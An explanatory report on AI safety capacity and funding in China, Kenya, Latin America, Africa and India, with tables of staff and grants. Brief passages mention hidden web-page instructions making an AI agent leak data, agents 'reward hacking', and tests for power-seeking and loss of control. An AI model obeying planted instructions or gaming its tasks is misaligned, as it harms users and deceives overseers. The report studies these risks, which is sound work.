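Even this figure overstates spending on catastrophic risk. The first projects the mission chose for this part included work on bias, privacy, explainability and tools for auditing algorithms, most of which is responsible AI in the wider sense. Some of the work could also be useful for safety in the narrow sense. For example, research on how to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, known as "machine unlearning", might one day make it possible to remove knowledge of how to make a weapon.

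The government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, ten months after it set the mission's budget. The institute uses a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central body coordinates universities and other partners. India could spend more than ₹20.46 crore, because ministries can add to the budget and the institute's partners may receive money from elsewhere. The figure still reflects how much importance the government gave the subject when it designed the mission, before most countries had a safety institute.

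### The international network, and what membership means

Ten of the eleven bodies in the table belong to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. India, China and the countries of Latin America were not founding members, and safety institutes in Latin America are still only proposals.

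The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes share testing methods and sometimes test models together. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The old name had already become inaccurate, because Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in February 2025 and the American institute had dropped "safety" from its name that June.

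The new name describes the network's technical work quite well and makes it easier for a government that dislikes the word "safety" to stay involved. It doesn't show whether members are doing more or less to prevent catastrophic harm. Britain's institute continued to study loss of control after its own renaming, while the American centre's priorities shifted a good deal.

Membership says little about a country's capacity. A government can join without having a laboratory, a minimum number of staff or the ability to test a frontier model. Australia was a founding member a year before it announced an institute. Germany and Italy signed the 2024 statement in Seoul that led to the network, and they have far larger research systems than some of the members, but they didn't join as founders in their own right. (They are represented indirectly through the EU.)

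Kenya is the clearest example of why membership in the network is a poor measure of government capacity. It is the only African country among the ten members, and it joined without an operating institute. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff and tens of millions of pounds a year. A map that marks both countries simply as members would overstate East Africa's capacity.

Kenya's membership is still useful. In 2025 the network tested whether language models' safeguards work as well in other languages as they do in English, and one of the ten languages was Kiswahili, which tens of millions of East Africans speak. Such tests require fluent speakers who can judge whether an answer is harmful, but not a large computing budget. Anyone can translate a question into Kiswahili, so people anywhere can exploit a safeguard that fails in that language.

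Membership also gives Kenyan officials regular contact with people who test frontier models, and a way to hear about problems that companies haven't publicised. How much Kenya benefits depends on whether it has government staff at home with time to use what they learn. The network doesn't pay for those staff, and neither do foreign grants to Nairobi research groups such as the ILINA Program.

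## China: domestic capacity that outside counts miss

China has far more AI safety research than English-language lists of organisations suggest, and Western foundations pay for very little of it. An American grant list with no Chinese recipients shows only that the funder isn't paying researchers in China, though readers may wrongly conclude that hardly anyone there works on AI safety.

### Why English-language counts come out low

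McAleese's 2025 list has five Chinese entries with a combined 45 FTEs, or 4 percent of the world total. The table shows these entries and one large omission from the list.

| Body | What it is | FTEs on the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Long-Term AI | Research centre in Beijing | 12 |
| Yaodong Yang's group | Alignment researchers at Peking University | 10 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of universities and state-backed institutes | 10 |
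| Concordia AI | Social enterprise in Beijing that studies and promotes AI safety | 8 |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Research institute in Beijing | 5 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Large state-backed research laboratory | not listed |

None of the six seems to publish what it spends on AI safety, and the staff numbers are outside estimates. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads both the Center for Long-Term AI and the Beijing Institute, so their combined 17 FTEs may count some people twice.

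Language explains part of the undercount. China AI Bulletin, a fortnightly newsletter, points out that the sources are in Chinese, that several agencies share responsibility for regulation, and that no one person can keep up with all the material. It says foreigners often discuss cooperation with China using an outdated picture of what people there are doing.

Searching for AI safety organisations also doesn't work very well in China. In the United States, these are often nonprofits with a website, a team page and a mission statement about catastrophic risk. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* observes that China lacks a nonprofit sector of this kind. A professor in Shanghai with six doctoral students working on how to control AI agents, for example, has no reason to found an organisation and will probably never appear on a list of AI safety organisations.

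Outside counts can also include too much, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An *anquan* evaluation of a language model might cover help with weapons, leaks of personal data or politically forbidden text, so always translating the word as "safety" overstates how much Chinese work fits the narrow definition.

### The association and the institutes behind it

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. Other governments had left China out of their network of safety institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the launch as a bid for inclusion. The association calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

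It works differently from either of them. Its Chinese name means "network" rather than "association", as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* explains. Its official address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University, and its members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry.

This structure makes the association almost impossible to include in a headcount. It has no staff of its own, so a count of zero would be accurate but would leave out all the work its members do. Counting all of its members' employees would include thousands of people with no connection to safety.

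A better approach is to look for the members' safety work directly. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* did this before the association existed, by searching open sources for government-linked institutions doing work similar to that of the British and American institutes. It covered most of the institutions that now make up the network. The 2025 launch therefore gave existing capacity a name and a diplomatic role, and probably added little new capacity at first.

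The association itself mostly brings people together. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, it hosted the event's first plenary session on AI safety. The head of a state-affiliated think tank warned at the session that people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference.

Its members Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT both evaluate models for risks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation to Chinese companies to register for CAICT's first round of the year. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July Chinese authorities had also begun building a safety benchmark for AI models. The benchmark addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents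 as fact), which are mostly outside the narrow definition.

Security agencies and standards bodies add capacity that a list of safety organisations would leave out. After OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, spread through China in early 2026, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published its own guide, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which got more than a million views on a Chinese social network. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, also lists the leaders of an official working group formed in 2026: a chair from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and vice-chairs from the same cybersecurity team, CAICT, and police and security-testing bodies.

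The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has written a 90-page report on the risks of AI agents. It proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report mainly covers data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also proposes limits on how autonomously an agent can act and ways for people to intervene, which address concerns closer to loss of control.

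It is hard to say how much of this official work concerns catastrophic risk because there is no public breakdown of staff or money by risk, but official interest seems to be growing. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of highly advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It also reported that by September 2026 China's AI regulator was drawing attention to both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

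Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026) found that neither China nor the United States had yet combined the capacity to evaluate models with authority over national security. China's much larger collection of institutes therefore gives it no clear advantage over the small American centre in acting on test results.

### Concordia AI's count of papers and research groups

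The best evidence on Chinese safety research in the narrow sense comes from Concordia AI's surveys, which count technical papers on frontier AI safety. The spring edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), found nearly 15 such papers a month over the previous six months. It named 11 key research groups, whose subjects included misuse in biology and chemistry, tests for power-seeking behaviour in language models, and ways to remove particular knowledge from a trained model.

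EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The edition also identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

Monthly output therefore almost quadrupled in two years, from 15 to 57. The exact growth rate isn't reliable, because the 2024 figure is a six-month average and the later one covers a single month, which may have been unusually busy. The rise is still too large to attribute entirely to the choice of month, though AI research in general has also grown quickly.

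Concordia's count is much narrower than ETO's, which found 6,772 Chinese safety papers from 2019 to 2024. If those papers increased at a steady percentage each year, about 2,100 of them came out in 2024. Concordia's rate at the time was equivalent to 180 a year:

180 ÷ 2,100 = 0.086, or about 9 percent

The comparison is rough because the two sources don't cover exactly the same papers. It suggests that about nine-tenths of what ETO counts as Chinese safety research is about subjects other than catastrophic risk, such as ordinary robustness and explainability. ETO's figures therefore greatly overstate China's work on catastrophic risk, but the remaining tenth is still far more than one would expect from the single Chinese research group on McAleese's technical list.

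The 28 groups also give a better guess at the number of people. The table replaces that one technical entry with all 28 groups, keeps McAleese's 35 Chinese non-technical staff, and leaves the figures for every other country unchanged.

| Full-time safety researchers per group | Researchers in 28 groups | China's total staff | China's share of the world list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 119 | 10% |
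| 5 | 140 | 175 | 14% |
| 10 | 280 | 315 | 23% |

An average of three people per group seems modest, given that McAleese attributed ten to Yang's. The higher rows are less plausible because many members of a university group work on several subjects at once. The shares also somewhat overstate China's position, since an equally careful search of American universities would add people there. China's true share is probably above 4 percent, and could well be two or three times that, but nothing here suggests it matches the American share.

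Concordia has an interest in how these numbers look. It hosts safety forums, advocates international cooperation and sends its staff abroad, and such visits are easier to arrange if foreigners believe that Chinese safety research is worth hearing about. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026.

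But Concordia is probably not inflating its paper counts to please the industry, because it also publishes results, in Chinese and English, that are unflattering to Chinese developers. Its risk monitor compares 47 frontier models on capabilities and on safety in five areas, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to misuse, Google's and xAI's were easier, and Chinese models were easier still. FAR.AI tested how well models resist attempts to get around their safeguards and found the same order, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

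The monitor's results also show why research output is a poor measure of how safe a country's models are, since a university can publish a good method long before any company uses it. In the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

### What the companies disclose

Chinese AI companies presumably employ many people who test and restrict their models, but they publish little about that work. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It found published, model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models had results available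 by the day of release.

SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 models. The companies may still have tested these models and kept the results private or given them only to regulators. The count also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, and includes some models from before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere published such tests. A count limited to each company's strongest recent models would be more informative.

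The companies show some signs of growing effort on safety. In autumn 2026 Concordia's newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, and new restrictions on using Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. It also covered DeepSeek's attempts to stop AI agents from "reward hacking", or finding ways to score well without doing the intended task. None of this coverage includes staff numbers. AI Frontiers found that companies had a poor record of keeping earlier safety commitments, so a new department is better evidence of intent than of capacity.

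### Who pays inside China

Chinese AI safety research gets most of its money from the state, universities and companies. The state awards competitive research grants, such as those of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, and supports institutes such as Shanghai AI Laboratory. Universities pay professors and support doctoral students, and most of Concordia's 28 groups are at universities. Companies pay for their own teams, and a few firms sell safety services to other businesses.

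Almost none of these amounts are public in a useful form. A research agency may publish its total budget, and a university may publish its income, but neither figure shows how much went to AI safety. India's budget has a separate line for safe and trusted AI, worth less than $500,000 a year. China has no comparable line, so a table of published budgets would leave China blank, although it almost certainly spends more than India.

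If Concordia's 28 groups have between 84 and 280 full-time safety researchers, and we assume each costs $50,000 a year, their staff would cost roughly $4m to $14m a year. Doctoral students cost much less than that, but the estimate leaves out computing power, company teams and government testing, so total spending in China is probably a good deal higher.

Private philanthropy appears to contribute very little. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". He blamed scarce philanthropy and the lack of established full-time jobs, and argued that the rules for nonprofits favour work inside existing institutions.

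A general lack of charitable giving doesn't explain the shortage. Chinese charities and Red Cross bodies received an estimated ¥151bn in donations in 2023, just over three-quarters of it from companies and 22 percent from individuals. Of that total, ¥14.6bn (about $2bn) was for scientific research, but EconoTimes notes that this category doesn't separate out AI safety. If one-thousandth of the research money went to AI safety, that would be about $2m, enough for 40 researchers at the cost assumed above. The published total is therefore compatible with both Corvino's description and a modest amount of unrecorded support.

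Philanthropy matters less to the total in China than in the United States because the state and universities already pay for much of the research. It matters more for work they're unlikely to fund, such as an independent group criticising a leading company or questioning government policy. China may therefore have a fairly good supply of technical researchers but very few outside critics. Concordia comes closest to filling that gap, with an estimated eight staff in 2025.

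### What foreign philanthropy pays for

The foreign grants most clearly connected with China pay for conversations between scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading researchers from China, the West and elsewhere to write joint assessments of AI risks. Five meetings have taken place since October 2023, in Ditchley Park in England, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

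The American Packard Foundation gave $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for 12 months. The recipient, listed in the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* entry, is the organisation that convenes the dialogues. It is usually called the Safe AI Forum and is based outside China. A count based on where recipients are legally based would therefore credit none of the $450,000 to China, even though the project depends on Chinese scientists and two of the five meetings took place in China.

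These sums are small for the field. The 2026 grant is less than the annual pay of one senior Horizon fellow in Washington. It could still be good value, since a few days of discussion among well-connected scientists might influence both governments. But it doesn't pay a Chinese laboratory to test models, and it isn't funding for Chinese AI safety research.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for the Oxford China Policy Lab similarly pays for a team in Britain. Western donors can fund research on China, or talks with Chinese scientists, without adding any jobs in China.

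Astralis Foundation funds some safety work in China but publishes no totals, and it is the main reason not to put the foreign total at zero. Coefficient Giving may also become more active, since it was looking for grantmakers with a China background in May 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. The known grants support the claim that Western philanthropy funds little of China's safety research, but they aren't enough to tell whether the amount is a few hundred thousand dollars a year or several million.

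Independent Chinese researchers are probably most affected, because they have few domestic donors to ask and the law restricts how foreign nonprofits can pay for work in China.

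## India, Africa and Latin America: what regional maps report

Africa and Latin America both have AI safety groups that McAleese's 2025 list missed. Most are small and depend on volunteers or short-term grants. India is harder to assess because maps made in the other two regions barely cover it.

Much of the evidence comes from maps, funding applications and personal accounts by people who work in these regions. They know about groups that American funders haven't heard of, and they notice when a programme closes. But they know their own city and language best, and many are looking for money, which gives them reason to stress both their achievements and their lack of resources.

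### Latin America

In 2026 a Brazilian researcher who had worked at the Oxford Internet Institute mapped Latin America's work on catastrophic risk from AI, drawing on conversations with local researchers and using an AI model to help find projects. The map covers training, technical research, government and funding, and deliberately leaves out most work on AI ethics.

The largest community on the map is the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), which began in 2024. Members take courses, reproduce recent safety papers in code and publish their own research, much of it from weekend hackathons. One project aims to develop more robust tests of whether AI models help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which fits even a strict reading of the narrow definition of AI safety.

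The hub's funding application, Manifund's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, describes a chat group of over 250 people and a team of 16 volunteers. According to the application, the hub has helped at least five members into full-time AI safety jobs, at employers including Apart Research and 80,000 Hours, and 20 into outside fellowships and training programmes. Some of them would presumably have got these jobs and places without the hub.

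The application lists four grants totalling $60,500. The hub said the terms of its existing funding allowed it to cover only running costs, not salaries, so the directors were paying a part-time operations lead and some community managers themselves. They wanted $27,000 to employ the equivalent of one and a half people for six months, at $3,000 a month each. One of the four grants is for $27,000, so a funder may already have met that request.

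Coefficient Giving also supports a research fellowship that grew out of the hub. The fellowship had six fellows in late 2025 and planned to take 15 in its next round. BAISH advertises a stipend of $600 a month for six months at 20 hours a week. At that rate, stipends for all 15 would cost $54,000, less than half the yearly pay of one ordinary Horizon fellow in Washington.

Two of Latin America's best-known programmes, Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship, have closed. Brazilians founded Condor Camp to introduce students to AI safety. It also ran in South Africa, where du Toit, a machine learning engineer, attended a week-long camp in November 2024. The AI Futures Fellowship was based at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. The map's compiler doesn't explain either closure, but recalls that outreach across the region's effective altruism groups ended because of the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency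 exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism.

#### No permanent laboratory

The compiler found no university laboratory in Latin America with permanent academic posts and computing power for technical AI safety. The region's universities have strong machine learning groups, but safety research mostly happens outside them, in people's spare time. A team that gets a promising result in a weekend therefore can't easily spend two years following it up.

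The map doesn't mention FAIR, a sister project that the Buenos Aires hub's website describes as an AI safety research organisation at the University of Buenos Aires. The map's finding could still be right if FAIR has no permanent posts or large computing budget.

Brazil contributes mainly through testing. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench to test whether models can be made to produce harmful content about different minority groups in English and Portuguese. They found that whether a model refuses can depend heavily on which group the request is about. The compiler counts this as safety research, although it addresses hate speech, which the narrow definition excludes.

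A larger regional project, LatamGPT, is an open language model trained on Latin American text. A Chilean research centre coordinates it, with support from the development bank CAF and Amazon's cloud business. It is meant to give the region its own model. The compiler found no systematic safety tests of it.

#### Money and proposed institutes

The compiler estimates that Coefficient Giving has provided roughly $800,000 to build up AI safety in Latin America, across a handful of grants, but gives no list of grants or dates to support the figure. At the Buenos Aires hub's proposed salaries, that would employ 22 people for a year. National science councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI research, but the compiler found no budget lines for safety in any of them.

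The compiler worries about dependence on one foreign funder. If the funder in California changed its priorities, several programmes could end at once. Local universities may also hesitate to host a project that looks like part of someone else's agenda, which would make it harder for groups to get the permanent posts that would reduce their dependence on foreign grants.

Two Brazilian institutions, the foreign policy think tank CEBRI and the technology institute ITS Rio, have proposed an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute". They want it to give technical advice but not regulate companies, because Brazil uses frontier models but doesn't build them. The proposal has no legal mandate or budget. Brazil also announced at the 2025 Paris summit that it would set up a safety institute with an environmental focus, but no government in the region had a safety institute in operation when the map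 came out.

Brazil's main AI bill does not create or fund an institute. It does include rules on general-purpose models and the reporting of serious incidents, as well as a ban on autonomous weapons, which is more than other Latin American bills offer on extreme risks. None of the Latin American laws or bills the compiler reviewed has a provision on loss of control.

The map's compiler acknowledges that it has gaps. It gives the most attention to Brazil and too little to Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean. It also leaves out biosecurity and Latin Americans who work at institutions abroad, such as the Brazilians at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and The Future Society.

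### Africa

The closest African equivalent to this map is a white paper, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), which combined contributions from 25 people at universities, think tanks and other organisations. It found meaningful government activity in only a handful of states (Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa) and no dedicated safety institute on the continent. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes but has no institute of its own.

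The writers were well placed to know, but they also had a stake in the answer. Seven of them worked for the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation focused on Africa. After the paper came out, the centre won part of a grant to run an African hub on AI safety. Another writer worked for Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which helped pay for the hub.

The table lists the main groups that describe themselves as working on AI safety. Nearly all of its information comes from those groups' own statements.

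| Group | Base | People | Known funding | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | Nairobi | no figure | $369,000 in 2025; up to $580,000 in 2026 | Research fellowships |
| AI Safety South Africa | Cape Town | three operations staff named in 2025 | $251,000 from two funders, plus money for fellows | Courses; 10 research fellows in 2026 |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Cape Town | places for 20 students | multi-year grant, amount not stated | University courses, workshops |
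| AI Safety East Africa | several countries | volunteers | none | 22 course graduates in 2025 |
| AI Safety Hub Nigeria | Nigeria | six leaders | no figure | Training, policy work |
| AI Safety Zambia | Zambia | no figure | no figure | Model testing, reports of local harms |

#### The ILINA Program

ILINA is the clearest African example of AI safety in the narrow sense. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard and is now a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* lists research topics including preventing large-scale biological attacks, using existing law to reduce catastrophic risk, and getting governments in the global south to worry more about existential risk.

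A later list, ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, is still about AI safety but focuses on more local evidence. It starts with African AI policymaking. The program invites projects that turn test results, or data on how AI affects African countries, into advice for governments there.

Open Philanthropy gave Abungu $294,000 for an earlier fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students across English-speaking Africa. More recent money has come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. ILINA's recommended funding rose by 57 percent between 2025 and 2026, but it became less secure because the part that doesn't depend on matching donations fell by two-thirds, from $369,000 to $121,000.

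ILINA has also sought smaller amounts. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, posted on Manifund, it asked for funding for a $12,000 stipend and travel support for each junior fellow. It was still $79,950 short of its goal, enough to cover six stipends. ILINA wanted to offer stipends comparable to those of similar fellowships elsewhere, since a good candidate in Nairobi may also have an offer from London.

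#### Cape Town

Cape Town is the only African city where several safety organisations clearly work together. AI Safety South Africa runs courses and helps people move into the field. In late 2025 it reported $117,000 from Open Philanthropy and $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute for research on evaluating models, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Two of its courses had drawn more than 100 participants each.

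Its largest project so far was a three-month research fellowship that ended in April 2026. Fellows studied problems such as how to make AI agents cooperate with each other and with people. More than 1,000 people applied and 10 took part. The fellows came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are African, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Applicants included people from Oxford and Stanford, so the number of applications is poor evidence of how many Africans want to work on AI safety.

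The fellows' work included a tool for testing whether AI agents faithfully represent people's views in a group discussion, and a benchmark for when agents should share private information. Each place was expected to cost about $20,500, including 46 percent for stipends, or about $205,000 for ten places. The organisers argue that Cape Town is cheaper than Britain or the United States, and easier to enter for researchers who struggle to get visas to those countries.

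The Survival and Flourishing Fund helped pay for the fellowship, but neither its 2025 nor its 2026 main round lists a grant to AI Safety South Africa. The donation page *AI Safety South Africa* lists Ashgro, an American fiscal sponsor, as the group's host. Anyone mapping grants by recipient would easily miss this funding.

The fellowship's partners included the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative, which also leads the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the Global Center on AI Governance. The hub's *About the Hub* emphasises present harms, particularly fake images and disinformation aimed at women and girls. It also lists planned workshops on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and a technical AI safety course for mathematics students. There are places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student.

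AI safety work has started to spread to nearby universities. In March 2026, the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University held a workshop with AI Safety South Africa on AI safety, cooperative AI and governance.

#### Volunteer groups and the missing 1.4 billion

Outside Nairobi and Cape Town, most groups are very small. Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* describes a group that received over 150 applications in 2025 and had enough volunteers to teach 40 people, 22 of whom finished. The founders paid for everything themselves. They asked for between $500 and $5,000 and said the group might become inactive without the money.

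ASH Nigeria hopes to become the first member of an African network of hubs and was talking to organisers in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. AI Safety Zambia, which began in 2026, tests frontier models and collects reports of voice-clone scams and deepfakes. Such groups' websites are better evidence of ambition than of capacity, since one person can build an impressive site in a weekend.

An organiser of AI safety courses in Nigeria has argued that the whole AI safety conversation leaves out Africa's 1.4 billion people, and gives three main reasons why this is a safety problem as well as an unfair one:

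- Companies train models largely on Western text and on the judgments of Western raters, so the models may learn the wrong norms for West Africa.
- Weak regulators give people fewer chances to notice and correct a slow loss of human oversight.
- African officials help negotiate international AI rules at the United Nations and elsewhere with almost no exposure to AI safety research.

The first point is a real problem, but it only sometimes affects the risk of catastrophe, because a model can handle Nigerian ideas of politeness badly and still reliably refuse to help with a weapon. The importance of the second depends on whether national regulators would have much influence over the most dangerous systems, which foreign companies build and mostly run abroad. The third is probably the easiest to act on, since a short course for a few dozen officials would cost little.

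The organiser also wrote that the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands". That is too low if part-timers count. AI Safety Hub Nigeria's six leaders, AI Safety South Africa's three operations staff and the co-founders of the East African group add up to more than ten, without counting anyone from ILINA. The estimate may be closer for people with a full-time salary. A reader replied with a list of other African initiatives, and the organiser had not heard of one of them, the Centre for AI Security and Access, which suggests that even people deeply involved in the field may know only part of it.

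#### Proposals for an African institute

Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute to lead testing, research and policy work, and the think tank Research ICT Africa supports something similar. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues for one regional institute under the African Union, because few of the continent's 54 countries could staff a good one alone. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) reports calls for an annual African Union forum on AI safety and for benchmarks in more than 25 African languages.

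A shared African institute makes sense for testing, since a Kiswahili test is useful in several countries. It could start with public models, which it can test without a company's permission. Testing unreleased models would be much harder to arrange, because the institute would have to persuade developers to cooperate while having a smaller budget and fewer technical staff than the British one.

### India

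India's non-government groups appear in these maps mainly as partners of organisations elsewhere. The *GCG Annual Report* (2026) from the Global Center on AI Governance, an African organisation, names two: the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Madras and Digital Futures Lab, a research group that studies technology and society. Both groups, along with ITS Rio and the Global Center, helped launch the Global South Network on Trustworthy AI at the AI summit India hosted in February 2026.

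Judging by their names and partners, both groups work mostly on responsible AI, though either may also do narrower work. Google promised the Madras centre $1m in 2022, about twice what the Indian government's main AI programme sets aside each year for safe and trusted AI. Google, which develops frontier models, thus helped start one of India's best-known centres for studying them.

India probably has more relevant groups than the two these sources list, since someone in São Paulo or Cape Town has little reason to know about a reading group in Hyderabad or three doctoral students in Delhi. ETO's count of Indian papers implies that many researchers there work on at least the broader subject. As in China, universities probably pay most of them.

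Grant titles don't help much in locating AI safety funding either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list includes $115,000 in 2021 for Emergent Ventures India, but that programme supports promising people and projects in general, and the money went through the Mercatus Center in the United States.

How much AI safety work India's non-government groups do is largely unknown, because no one has mapped them properly. Researchers would have to start with university departments and think tanks and ask each what it works on and who funds it. They would also have to decide how to treat the research laboratories that Google and Microsoft run in Bengaluru.

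### The larger sums for responsible AI

Development agencies spend far more on responsible AI in Africa than AI safety funders spend there. The biggest programme with public figures is Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), which IDRC runs with Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* puts the current phase at more than CAD100m.

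The programme began in 2020 with CAD20m from IDRC and Sweden's development agency for work in Africa. According to AI4D's *About*, the British and Canadian partners announced £38m for a new phase at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, and another £20m in 2024 to extend it to Asia and the Pacific. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), an official review, gives a total of £63.6m over five years, of which Britain pays £53m.

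The table compares it with other grants in these regions. Dollar amounts are approximate.

| Funding | Purpose | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4D, 2024–2029 | Responsible AI in Africa and Asia | $85m | $17m |
| AI4D Africa, 2020–2025 | Responsible AI in Africa | $14m | $2.8m |
| Gates Foundation grant in Nigeria, from November 2025 | AI for health, farming and education | $4.6m | $1.6m |
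| Coefficient Giving in Latin America | AI safety | $0.8m | dates unknown |
| ILINA Program, 2026 round | AI safety | up to $0.6m | one award |

The Gates Foundation's *Pan-Atlantic University Foundation* (2025) records a grant of $4,625,024 over 35 months for a national platform in Nigeria to spread responsible AI in health, farming and education. That is almost six times what Coefficient Giving is thought to have spent on AI safety in all of Latin America.

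AI4D has funded the kind of permanent base that the Buenos Aires researchers lack. By April 2025 it had set up 12 laboratories at public universities in 11 African countries, plus three policy centres. Its grantees had contributed to national AI strategies in Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, though a contribution could mean anything from writing a chapter to attending one meeting. FCDO rated the programme highly in the review, but it also funds the programme.

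#### Why safety totals leave this money out

IDRC defines responsible AI as AI that is "safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable", and "safe" covers a very wide range of problems. AI4D has supported a project to help Nigerian farmers grow and sell yellow peppers, and software that turns spoken English into Kenyan Sign Language. These projects may be excellent, but they do nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe.

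AI4D is also easy to miss, because people who compile AI safety totals usually start from known AI safety funders, and an aid agency isn't one. Even if they found it, they couldn't separate the relevant part from the rest using its published totals.

Including the whole AI4D programme would hardly change the global total, since its $17m a year is less than 1 percent of the $1.85bn that the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. The effect on Africa's total would be much larger. Without AI4D, that total is about $0.8m, made up of the ILINA award and the full cost of the Cape Town fellowship. If two-thirds of AI4D's money went to Africa, as the two announcements suggest, including it would make the total about 15 times as large. Africa would look far less neglected, but almost none of the added money would be for catastrophic risk.

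It is better to count only the parts that overlap. The clearest is the Cape Town hub, which IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes as the first laboratory in the network to specialise in policy and governance. The size of its grant isn't stated, but IDRC's *Call for concept notes*, for a different AI4D project, offered up to CAD1m over three years. A grant of that size would provide roughly $230,000 a year and add almost 30 percent to the $0.8m. Counting all of it would overstate the overlap, since much of the hub's work is on present harms.

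The rest of AI4D is still worth recording in a separate column. It trains people who could later test models for catastrophic risks, though it doesn't add to what African countries currently do about those risks.

### The dispute over present harms

Many researchers in these regions doubt that catastrophic risk deserves the attention it gets. The best-known critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, are both American. They argue that talk of human extinction draws money, attention and legitimacy away from people whom AI systems are already harming, and that it reflects the outlook of a small circle in Silicon Valley. In Latin America, this argument adds to an older worry about depending on foreign technology.

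At the Cape Town hub's launch, researcher Chinasa Okolo said Western approaches to AI safety often exclude "the lived realities of the Global South" (TechAfrica News, 2025). Okolo wanted to widen the field with tests in more languages and more public participation.

Orembo's version is also moderate. Orembo accepts deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons as legitimate concerns but separates these "model risks" from "deployment risks", which depend on where and how people use a system, such as credit scoring that shuts out informal workers or a welfare system that offers no way to appeal. A model could pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms. Orembo adds that many safety rules rely on working courts, regulators and a free press. Publishing a test report, for example, achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it.

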